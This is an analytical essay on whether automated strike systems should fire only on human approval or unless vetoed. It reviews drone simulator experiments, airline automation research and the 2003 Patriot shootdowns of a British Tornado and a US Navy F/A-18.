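# Veto defaults versus affirmative consent in automated strike approval

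## The two rules and what happens when the human does nothing

An automated strike system identifies objects or people as possible targets and proposes attacks on them; some systems also carry out the attacks. Armed forces that keep a person in this process must choose a default in advance, which is what the system does if that person doesn't respond. Under the approval rule (affirmative consent), an attack happens only if a human explicitly approves it, so the default is not to attack. Under the veto rule (approve-unless-vetoed), the default is to attack unless a human stops it in time.

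Suppose that software aboard a surveillance drone classifies a truck as a mobile rocket launcher and sends an operator a target nomination, a proposal to attack a particular object or person. The operator's screen shows an image, a location and a recommended weapon. The truck is ninety seconds away from a wood that will hide it. Under the approval rule, the screen also has buttons to approve or reject the strike, and the system fires only if the operator approves. Under the veto rule, the screen instead has a countdown and a cancel button, and the system fires when the countdown reaches zero unless the operator cancels.

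| Operator's response | Approval rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Strike | Strike |
| No | No strike | No strike |
| None in time | No strike | Strike |

The two rules give the same results if the operator answers every nomination in time and would judge the truck the same way under either rule. The second condition can fail, since a default may shift what people choose even when they do answer, a possibility familiar from organ donation law. Apart from that possible effect, the rules differ only in the bottom row.

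If the truck in that row is a launcher, silence under the approval rule leads to a missed strike, meaning that nobody attacks a valid target in time. If it is a farm truck loaded with pipes, silence under the veto rule leads to a wrongful strike, an attack on something that nobody should have attacked. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the first an error of omission and the second an error of commission. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell ran a simulator in which one person supervised four armed drones, and they counted weapons released on the wrong targets as errors of commission.

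These labels describe what happened to the target. Other writers use the same words for what the operator did. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force study of transport aircraft, defines errors of commission as incorrect control actions and errors of omission as a pilot's failure to act or intervene when required. By these definitions, an operator who allows a wrongful strike by failing to press the cancel button has made an error of omission. Olson finds that, in general, automation has reduced pilots' errors of commission and increased their errors of omission. If the same holds for weapons operators, failures to respond will make up a growing share of their mistakes, and the default will determine what harm those failures do.

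### Levels 5 and 6

The distinction between veto and consent is older than armed drones. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from the human doing everything (level 1) to the computer acting alone and ignoring the human (level 10). In the version that Cummings and Mitchell reproduce, a level 4 computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the human. The line between levels 5 and 6 matters most here because the action goes ahead without a human act only at level 6 and above.

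Human factors researchers use the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception", which Cummings and Mitchell match to levels 5 and 6 respectively. The Airbus A320 airliner is an early example of management by consent, because it will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. The match is a little loose in practice, because Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment had no level 5 condition. They treat its level 4 display, which only made recommendations, as the nearest thing to management by consent. This matters little here, because the human's silence has the same effect at levels 4 and 5.

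Legal and policy writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar's essay on international law and targeting software, describes human-in-the-loop weapons as those that deliver force only on a human command. Sensors find and track a target and alert an operator, who approves or denies the engagement, as under the approval rule. IT Revolution, a business publisher, uses "human on the loop" for a system that operates by itself while a person monitors it and can override it at any time. This term usually corresponds to the veto rule, but it is broader, because a person who can override a system at any time may still get no announcement or pause before a particular action. For example, a battery that fires and then lets the operator destroy the missile in flight has a human on the loop, but it is at level 7. Governments' weapons directives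 add further legal categories.

Level 6 differs from level 7 in having a veto window, the time between when the system announces an automated action and when it carries it out, during which a human can stop it. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, a colored box appeared beside a drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before each automatic action, yellow for arming a weapon and red for firing it, and the operator could use the box to veto the action. If the window shrinks to nothing, level 6 becomes level 7. If it is shorter than the time a person needs to study the image, the operator can still cancel the strike but has no good basis for deciding whether to do so.

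A third design, active choice, has no default. The operator must answer yes or no before the process continues. The console might, for instance, withhold the next nomination until the operator has dealt with the truck. This keeps a nomination from going unanswered in a queue, but if the operator is still undecided when the truck reaches the wood, the target escapes, just as it would under the approval rule. Active choice can therefore force an answer only when the decision can wait, and an operator who must answer to clear the screen may answer carelessly.

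*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, so any gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. The paper proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. For strikes, this seems a fair objection to relying too heavily on the scale. An operator with live video and ten minutes to veto an attack may have more control over it than one who approves a new nomination every five seconds, although the first works at level 6 and the second at level 5. The level specifies what happens if the operator does nothing, but not how much thought goes into an approval.

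### What silence can mean

Under the veto rule, a system treats the absence of a veto as permission. The operator may have examined the truck and agreed that it was a launcher. But the operator may also have been looking elsewhere, working on another nomination, or pressing a cancel button that had lost its connection to the drone. In each case, the system registers a countdown that ended with no cancel command.

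Inattention is common in this kind of work. Olson reviews psychological research showing that people are poor monitors and often miss critical events. Simulator studies of flight crews similarly show that pilots who have handed a task to the automation often do not watch it closely enough to catch problems. Olson also describes an inverted-U relation between workload and performance. Pilots with too little to do grow bored and monitor badly, while those with too much to do fix on a few conspicuous cues and ignore the rest, which is called cognitive tunneling. Olson gives cognitive tunneling as one explanation for the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines jet in the Florida Everglades, when the crew was absorbed in a burned-out landing gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was slowly descending. An operator may therefore be silent because of either boredom or overload, and a remedy for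 one, such as adding tasks, could make the other worse.

Time pressure adds to the difficulty because people who are short of time use less of the available information and tend to lock in on one strategy. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia, accepted a hurried change of approach and entered the wrong navigation point. By Olson's account, they took almost a minute to realize that they were heading nearly 180 degrees off course. These were trained pilots with every reason to care, and they took about twice as long to notice a gross error as Cummings and Mitchell's operators had to veto a shot. The comparison is limited, since flying an airliner is a different task from vetting a target and one accident cannot establish a standard reaction time.

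Sometimes the human objects and the machine does not respond. At Nagoya in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots pushed on the controls to continue the landing, but this could not override the autopilot of that period. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A failed communications link would have a similar effect on a remote strike, because the announcement might never reach the operator or the veto might never reach the weapon. If an enemy jams the link, the strike cannot happen under the approval rule, but it goes ahead under the veto rule because the only person who could stop it has been cut off.

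Engineers can make the operator's silence less ambiguous. A system could start the countdown only after the operator's console confirms that it has displayed the nomination, and stop it if the link drops. These checks would deal with many broken connections, but they would not distinguish an operator who agrees from one who is looking at the screen but thinking about something else. Requiring the operator to press a button for "I have seen this and do not object" would turn the veto rule into the approval rule.

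Approval does not always reflect judgment either. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, can operate under both rules. A biased operator presses "approve" under the approval rule and lets the countdown run under the veto rule. Villar argues that when software hands people finished target profiles, their authorization may not reflect any real assessment of whether the attack is lawful. That is a serious criticism of the approval rule, but an approval at least shows that somebody was present and did something, which an uncanceled countdown does not.

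### One system, several rules

A strike is rarely a single decision, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* recounts that later refinements of the ten-level scale divide automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) points out that each stage can have its own level. It also distinguishes between the last two stages, since the human has to choose whether to comply with a decision the machine proposes, but whether to rely on an action the machine takes. Misplaced trust does more damage at these stages than at the earlier ones.

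For a strike, the corresponding steps are roughly to classify an object, nominate it as a target, fire on it and possibly abort afterward. Software might classify the truck with no human check, add it to a target list unless an analyst objects, and fire only if an operator approves. The operator would then be approving a shot at an object already labeled as a launcher, on a list that an analyst may never have read, though the software's makers could truthfully say that a human is in the loop.

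Cummings and Mitchell make a related criticism of earlier drone experiments, which gave a single level of automation to tasks as different as flying the aircraft and managing its weapons. In their own veto condition, the computer armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it, but the targets came from a mission plan made before takeoff. Such an experiment therefore provides evidence about the firing step, but much less about target nomination.

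The two rules have the opposite effect on a strike when they apply to aborting it rather than firing. Under an approval rule, a weapon in flight aborts only if a human approves the abort, so the strike continues if the human does nothing. Under a veto rule, the weapon aborts unless a human objects, so the strike ends if the human does nothing. A designer who wants to avoid wrongful strikes would therefore use the approval rule for firing and the veto rule for aborting. Asking whether a system requires human approval is not useful without specifying which action needs approval.

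### Why designers choose one or the other

The main argument for the veto rule is that operators may not have time to approve each engagement. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defense, attributes the move toward automatic engagement to faster threats and the need for each operator to handle more of them. Patriot, the Army's air defense missile system, has semi-automatic and automatic modes. Its crews used the automatic mode, with human monitoring, against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars.

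*Time-criticality* is the name that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software work, gives to the underlying ratio:

time-criticality = time available for the decision ÷ time a competent person needs to review it

When the ratio falls below one, a person cannot properly approve each action, and the choice is between automating without such approval and not automating at all. In the truck example, a careful review might take sixty of the ninety seconds available, a ratio of 1.5, so the approval rule is workable. If five trucks appear together, all ninety seconds from the wood, a single operator finishes the first review after sixty seconds and would finish the second after 120, when the trucks have gone. The other four nominations get no complete review, so under the approval rule all four trucks escape, and under the veto rule the system attacks all four. An enemy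 exploits this limit in a saturation attack by sending more missiles at once than the defenders can deal with individually.

The arithmetic supports the veto rule less than it first appears to, because a human who has no time to consider an approval has no time to consider a veto either. The countdown has to end before the target gets away. For those four trucks, the veto rule preserves the machine's speed but very little human judgment. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the machine is right and how much harm its mistakes cause.

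The main argument against a veto default is that a mistaken strike can have serious consequences and cannot be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because people can accept a reversible error and correct it. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may not be feasible where a mistaken weapon release would have such serious consequences, even if it improves overall performance. They suggest reserving higher levels of automation for missions such as reconnaissance.

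Their reasoning is strongest where a missed target will probably turn up again. It is weaker for a crew defending a city against ballistic missiles, because the damage from a missile that gets through is also irreversible. But wrongful strikes happen in air defense too. Hawley and colleagues credit Patriot's automatic operation with success against ballistic missiles, but also report an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks.

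## Simulator experiments with drones and airliners

In a simulator, researchers can give operators the same targets under both a veto default and an affirmative consent rule. Accident investigators know what happened under one rule and can only guess what would have happened under the other. Several teams have run this comparison with drones, and their results disagree. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the operators let the countdown run out.

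The earliest of these drone experiments is also the most favorable to the approval rule. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had operators look for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They compared manual control, management by consent (the approval rule) and management by exception (the veto rule), with a decision aid that was correct either always or 95 percent of the time. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) describe the performance advantages of management by consent over both alternatives as clear. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, a master's thesis in human factors, adds that operators completed their missions more efficiently under consent than under exception and had better situation awareness, a grasp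 of what is happening and what will probably happen next.

Management by exception did worse even under these conditions, which should have suited the veto rule because a decision aid that is right at least 19 times out of 20 needs little correction. But greater efficiency does not necessarily mean fewer wrongful strikes, and the machine made too few errors for the experiment to show much about how well operators catch them under each rule.

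### Operators who beat the countdown

Two years later, Ruff and a larger group of colleagues compared the rules again in *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2004). This time they found no difference, because the operators acted before the timer ran out and the software never proceeded without a response.

The experiment also varied how long operators had to override the machine. Shorter limits raised their workload and hurt their performance. A countdown can therefore do harm even if it never runs out. An operator with three proposals on the screen has to deal first with the one with the least time left, even if another matters more. Under the approval rule, a proposal can wait until the operator has finished something else, as long as the target stays where it is.

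Later accounts of this experiment differ. Cummings and Mitchell report that it found no difference between the rules, while Reynolds writes that management by exception led to higher workload and poorer performance. Both accounts may be partly right. The rules may have produced similar results overall, while the short time limits that are part of management by exception made that rule look worse. Either way, the 2004 experiment is weak evidence that consent is generally better.

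Reynolds's own experiment involved 24 university students: eight student pilots, eight student air traffic controllers and eight human factors students. Each ran one simulated mission under each rule. A drone followed a preset route and sent back 15 images of ground vehicles, and a target recognizer drew red boxes around the vehicles it classified as threats. The recognizer was only 80 percent reliable, so the students had to check the boxes and correct any errors. They also had to respond to intruding aircraft and to a panel of warning lights.

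Under management by consent, the students had to accept or reject each image. Under management by exception, the software processed an image after 15 seconds unless the student had already dealt with it. Students who needed longer could restart the countdown with a hold button. This is a generous version of the veto rule, because a real target may leave before the operator has decided.

The students processed 95.5 percent of the images correctly under consent and 95.6 percent under exception, taking an average of 3.5 and 3.7 seconds per image, respectively, of the 15 seconds available. Reynolds had predicted that consent would make them more accurate and exception would make them faster, but neither prediction held. Workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly either. A later article, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*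 (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013), appears to report the same experiment, so the thesis and the article should count as one null result.

A null result sometimes means only that the researchers tested too few people. Reynolds's accuracy figures are more informative than that. The statistical error of the difference between the two rules follows from the variance that he reports:

standard error = √(2 × 12.19 ÷ 24) ≈ 1.0 percentage point

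The variance that remains after allowing for differences between students is 12.19, and 24 is the number of students. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from about two percentage points in favor of consent to about two in favor of exception. Two percentage points on 15 images is about a third of an image, so any effect of the rule on average accuracy in this task was small.

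A default might also shift what people choose even when they do respond. The students usually responded long before the deadline, so a large effect of this kind should have shown up in their accuracy, but it did not.

The results also show little sign of automation bias. A student who accepted every red box without checking it would have scored about 80 percent, if the recognizer's reliability is a rate per image. To reach 95 percent, the students must have corrected roughly three quarters of its mistakes under both rules. But the task was easy. Threats and harmless vehicles differed visibly in color, and the students told them apart in less than four seconds. An operator deciding whether a truck carries rockets or pipes has a much harder job and may rely more on the machine.

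### The MIT strike simulation

In the experiments so far, the operators mostly confirmed or corrected what a machine had found. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the full account of an experiment in which the computer also fired the weapons, the simulation with four armed drones that Cummings and Mitchell describe. Its evidence that the veto rule improves performance but leads to more wrongful strikes is weaker than its frequent citation for that lesson suggests.

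Twelve people took part, nine of them Air Force officers or officer cadets. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised two 30-minute missions against 19 targets. The quieter mission contained seven unexpected changes, such as a new target or a drone failure, and the busier one contained 13. Each target had a ten-second window for arming a weapon, followed by 20 seconds for firing it. Each participant used only one of four displays, with three people assigned to each display.

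| Condition | What the display added | Who armed and fired | If the operator did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (level 1) | A table of times and targets | Operator | No strike |
| Passive (level 2) | A color-coded timeline | Operator | No strike |
| Active (level 4) | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested delays | Operator | No strike |
| Super active (level 6) | The timeline, with veto boxes | Computer | Strike |

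Only the super active condition used the veto rule. In the other three, as under the approval rule, the default was not to fire, and a drone circled its target until the operator armed and fired. But none of these three tested the approval rule itself, because the computer never proposed a shot for the operator to accept. Even the active display recommended only schedule changes, such as asking headquarters to delay a strike so that two drones would not need attention at once.

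Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 because they judged it similar to level 6. That may be reasonable in a study mainly about workload, but it removes the most important condition for comparing defaults.

Participants could earn up to 1,000 points, mostly for destroying the right targets and assessing the damage afterward. In the busier mission, operators under the veto rule scored significantly higher than those with the active display. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the displays made no real difference, was 0.032. Operators under the veto rule did not score significantly higher than those with the manual or passive display, and in the quieter mission there were no significant differences.

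The veto rule clearly outperformed only one display, which had an unusual flaw. Its warnings about busy periods led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule. They kept asking headquarters for delays until the last moment, when approval had become very unlikely, and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. This is a useful finding about warnings, but it provides little evidence that vetoes work better than approvals.

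The ranking of the displays may also depend on the scoring. Operators lost 45 points for destroying a forbidden target, the same number they earned for correctly destroying an average target, so one wrongful strike counted about as much as one missed strike. A commander who thought killing friendly troops was ten times as bad as missing a target would have to deduct 450 points. Mitchell and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that bombing a wrong target is probably much worse than missing one.

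### Eight wrong targets

The only wrongful strikes possible in this experiment were attacks on targets that headquarters had canceled. Headquarters sometimes canceled a target during a mission by sending a red chat message with an audible alert, and the operator then had to make sure that no drone attacked it. The experiment therefore tested whether operators noticed new orders and acted on them in time, but not whether they could tell that a machine had misidentified something, which is the more common worry about target nominations.

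The twelve operators destroyed eight canceled targets, seven in the busier missions and one in the quieter ones. Each operator nominally faced three cancellations in the busier mission and two in the quieter one, for a group total of 60, so the error rate was about 13 percent. Workload made a significant difference (p = 0.034), but the level of automation did not (p = 0.878).

The manual display produced the most wrongful strikes, followed by the veto condition and then the passive and active displays. With the manual, passive and active displays, no weapon could fire without a human command. If the default were the main cause of wrongful strikes, operators using these three displays should have done about equally well.

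With so few participants, the experiment had little chance of settling the matter. Even if all three veto operators had made more errors in the busier mission than all three users of the passive display, the result could easily have been chance. Six people can be split between two displays in 20 ways, and in two of these one group has the three highest error counts. Chance alone would therefore produce a, complete separation in one direction or the other 10 percent of the time, so a comparison of ranks between two displays could not have reached the usual 5 percent threshold. Neither the lack of a significant difference nor the raw counts can show whether the veto rule is safe or dangerous.

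The popular lesson probably comes partly from the researchers' own summaries, which state the findings more firmly than the data support. The executive summary of the full report mentions "a greater number of catastrophic events" under management by exception, but leaves out the manual operators' worse record and the lack of statistical significance. In the body of their paper, Cummings and Mitchell write that the errors "may be a case of automation bias", while the abstract says that operators exhibited evidence of it.

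Operators under the veto rule understood the current situation best but still let wrongful strikes through, so the researchers infer automation bias, meaning that the operators were content to leave the firing to the computer. This is plausible, but the evidence that they understood the situation best is shaky. Cummings and Mitchell say it comes from questions that operators answered by chat during the missions. But in the full report, Mitchell and colleagues explain that they dropped those questions because the answers did not agree with observers' ratings, and they attribute the same test results to the ratings.

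The rating for awareness of the current situation depended on two indicators, one of which was how long drones sat idle over targets because the operator had lost track of them. Under the veto rule the computer fires by itself, so a drone has less reason to sit idle, and an operator could get a high rating without having noticed much. If that happened, the apparent paradox may only reflect how awareness was measured.

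There are also simpler explanations for the errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the manual operators were overloaded, were concentrating on a fixed screen-scanning routine, and usually had little time between a cancellation and the scheduled strike. Short notice would also affect operators under the veto rule. Someone who reads a cancellation ten seconds before a weapon fires may fail to stop it even if they have no special trust in the computer.

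The three veto operators had nominally five cancellations each, or about 15 in total, and they correctly prevented an attack on a canceled target in 13 cases. They used the veto box in only five of these. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. The veto window was thus a secondary safeguard for these operators, and a system that let them cancel a shot but not change the plan would have taken away the method they used more often.

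### Missed targets and unnoticed drones

Operators missed about nine strikes for every wrongful one. The miss rates that Mitchell and colleagues list for each target add up to 14 misses in the quieter missions and 60 in the busier ones. These rates combine all four displays, so they cannot be used to work out how many misses the veto rule prevented. But the rule could help prevent misses, because the system would fire automatically on a target that the operator had forgotten.

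Drones waited mostly because operators had not noticed that they needed attention. This accounted for 63 percent of waiting time in the quieter missions and 72 percent in the busier ones, while waiting for the operator to finish with another drone accounted for only 5 and 11 percent. One overloaded operator left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed all three of its remaining targets. An operator who can overlook a drone for that long could easily overlook a veto box that stays open for 30 seconds.

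The veto rule reduced total waiting time but freed less of the operators' attention than the researchers had expected. Mitchell and colleagues measured spare attention by how quickly operators answered routine questions from headquarters. Veto operators were on average as slow as manual operators, while users of the passive and active displays answered faster. The researchers suggest that people who no longer carry out the actions themselves have to work harder to keep track of events. If they are right, handing the firing to a computer does not give the operator correspondingly more time to check each shot.

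They preferred the passive display, which they considered the only one that performed reliably. It left arming and firing to the operator but replaced the manual display's table of times with a timeline. Its users had a moderate score, a low workload and, along with users of the active display, the fewest wrongful strikes. The manual and passive conditions had the same default, so any real difference between them came from how the information was presented. Each condition had only three operators, so the result is more a reason for further tests than an established finding.

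These drone experiments are also old. The most recent was published in 2013 and appears to use data from a 2009 thesis. Reynolds's simulator used a target recognizer with a preset error rate, and the MIT simulation took its targets from a plan made before takeoff. Neither provides direct evidence of how operators in 2025 or 2026 would treat nominations from current software, whose mistakes may be less obvious.

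### When consent is uninformed

The approval rule prevents wrongful actions only if the person who approves an action understands it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how often this condition fails among experienced professionals. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict, and the pilots had to notice it and refuse or correct what the automation was about to do.

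In some descents, the clearance itself contained incompatible goals. A controller might ask for a height and a speed that the aircraft cannot reach together. In others, the clearance made sense but the aircraft's automated systems carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation proceed. They were particularly bad at detecting the second kind. They missed conflicts most often when the automation did more than they expected.

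This last result matters for strikes because an operator can approve one attack and get another. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a single truck, and the system also switches to a larger bomb because the recommended one is unavailable. The operator's consent will be on record, but it was for a different attack. A careful operator who checks whether the truck is really a launcher may still miss the switch, because nothing about the truck looks wrong. To catch it, the operator would need to know what the system normally does after an approval and see that it is about to do something else.

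Based on how the pilots performed and what they said while flying, Olson and Sarter conclude that the systems gave poor feedback and that the pilots had difficulty predicting what the automation would do next. Time pressure made detection worse. The researchers were especially concerned about plans to send clearances to aircraft digitally. Their concern also applies to any system that relies on an operator's consent to coordinate human and machine.

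All 30 pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse with a veto. There is little reason to expect they would have done better. A pilot who overlooks a conflict when the system asks for approval will probably also overlook it during a veto countdown, and the action goes ahead either way. Requiring approval has an advantage over a veto only when the operator doesn't answer, or when having to answer makes the operator look more closely.

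Reynolds cites 1998 work by Olson and Sarter, which found that airline pilots generally preferred management by consent but shifted toward management by exception when workload, complexity or time pressure was high, presumably because busy pilots want fewer things to approve. But time pressure also made pilots in the 2001 experiment worse at detecting conflicts. Operators may therefore ask for the veto rule when they are least able to use a veto well.

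Switching between rules also has drawbacks. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Calhoun and others in which operators assigned sensor tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. Operators performed better when both tasks had the same level of automation, apparently because they were less likely to lose track of which mode each task was in. A strike system that nominates targets under the veto rule and fires under the approval rule might cause similar confusion. An operator could assume that a colleague has already approved a nominated target, or wait for an approval request that never comes. This is an extrapolation from a task without weapons, and the protection of a human check before firing may well justify some confusion.

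Better displays seem more promising than a change of rule for fixing some of these failures. Porat and colleagues had five experienced military drone operators monitor the condition of five drones by comparing readings on a screen with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. The designers then put all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal readings. This cut the time to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults after an average of five seconds. The same five people used both versions, so practice may explain some of the gain. A display that shortened strike reviews as much would let an operator examine more nominations before the targets escape, under either rule.

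The new display did not help the operators find the source of a fault, which had taken them 13 minutes on average with the old one. They could quickly see that something was wrong, but not what it was. In a strike system, a warning of this kind might be enough to justify a veto. An operator can reasonably stop an attack because of an unexplained doubt, but has to know what the target is before approving it.

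## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three airmen aboard. A Patriot crew can work under either the approval rule or the veto rule, and the two shots seem to have come about differently, although writers on autonomous weapons usually discuss them together. A crew probably decided to fire on the Tornado, whereas a missile launched at the F/A-18 when the officer in charge only wanted to get ready.

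### Two modes in one system

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar transmitters) or something else. The system can then engage in one of two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by the US Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the human errors behind the shootdowns. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

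Choosing a mode therefore means choosing between the approval rule and the veto rule. Hawley and colleagues describe switching to automatic as trading control to the computer. The operator gives up nearly all control, because automatic mode offers few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it, and little time to do that. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) puts the veto window at a few seconds, while operators in the drone simulators had 15 seconds or more.

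When Hawley asked one of the contractor's engineers about the logic of Patriot's automatic mode, the engineer told him that they had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer controlled the battle. This was reasonable in a nuclear war, where commanders would tolerate a great deal of risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and its software is more likely to misclassify what it tracks. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the 2003 shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that military accidents can originate in software design decisions made decades earlier, and Patriot's use of Safeguard's logic fits that argument well.

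When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units to leave the automatic mode off. The Army kept the feature mainly because some Cold War battles might call for it. Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. According to Hawley, such an engagement is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly.

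By his account, the Army came out of that war complacent about the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft. The record that impressed the Army was also doubtful. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, published in April 2003, reports that the Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted and later reduced this to 24 destroyed warheads. A congressional study found that the best evidence supported between zero and four. These figures cast doubt on the success that led the Army to rely on the automatic mode, but they are little evidence of how well the mode chose targets, because a missile can miss a target that the software chose correctly.

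### The Tornado

The first loss happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, which was still 22 March in Britain, so sources give both dates. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry, describes the sequence of events.

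The Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, and its crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighboring battery, and could not see the wider picture of who was flying where.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for one coming directly toward them. The criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

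They then checked the track with the identification friend or foe system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but they received no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had failed, most likely because it lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted form of the signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Both failures made the false classification look more credible, although neither was evidence of an enemy missile.

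The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defense. The missile struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, on an Australian Army website, puts the time from the false classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes. Both figures may be correct, since the longer one also includes the missile's flight.

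### Who fired at the Tornado?

The board's summary does not name the mode, but it states that the crew "launched the missile", and the board had access to witness statements from British and American personnel. A US Central Command investigation also concluded that the crew fired, and it found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the crew acted on the system's recommendation. Bode and Watts quote an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. These accounts suggest semi-automatic mode, in which the system proposes a target and a human approves the shot.

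Hawley, by contrast, describes the shootdowns as the work of "an armed robotic system used in automatic mode" in a letter to Armed Forces Journal, *Controlling armed robots* (2011). Bode and Watts quote the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as also calling Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". A statement to Parliament by Caplin (2004), then a junior British defense minister, is consistent with either mode, because he said only that the battery misidentified the aircraft and engaged it.

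In the Ministry of Defence summary, "autonomous" describes a battery working without its own links to battalion headquarters, and a human can still fire every shot. The word has added to the confusion because a reader could easily take it to mean automatic firing, as in FlightGlobal's 2004 report that the battery was in "autonomous mode".

The public evidence favors a human launch but does not settle the question. Two official inquiries describe a human launch, while Hawley's letter covers both incidents in a single phrase. But Hawley had read documents from the Army's inquiry, and an investigator might loosely say that a crew fired when it had let an automatic shot go ahead.

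If the crew did fire in semi-automatic mode, the approval rule failed in the Tornado case, because the operators consented to an attack on a missile that did not exist. The default makes little difference when operators are this convinced. In automatic mode they would presumably have let the shot go ahead, since they would have believed the same symbol and had the same lack of response from the identification system.

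The choice between the two rules could have made a difference for a hesitant crew. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew that waited would therefore probably have spared the aircraft under the approval rule, even without identifying it, whereas under the veto rule the missile would have launched. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which removed much of the protection that the approval rule offers an unsure operator.

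### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units improvised an extra check. Hawley, the main source for this account, writes that commanders had units put their launchers in standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before the system engaged anything. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this added an approval requirement to a system that otherwise fired unless an operator vetoed the engagement.

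On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the battalion officer overseeing the batteries, wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

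The weapon was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile to detect, and the seeker locked on to a Navy F/A-18 flying nearby. The collision killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The standby arrangement failed because one command had two functions. Returning a launcher to ready made it available, and in automatic mode it also removed the last barrier to firing. The procedure resembled affirmative consent because the tactical director gave an order before the shot, but he was consenting only to a preparation. Airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator similarly accepted one maneuver and got another. After the order, the crews had at most a short time to veto the launch, and the director had no reason to do so because he did not expect one. An approval button labeled "fire" would have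 avoided this particular mistake.

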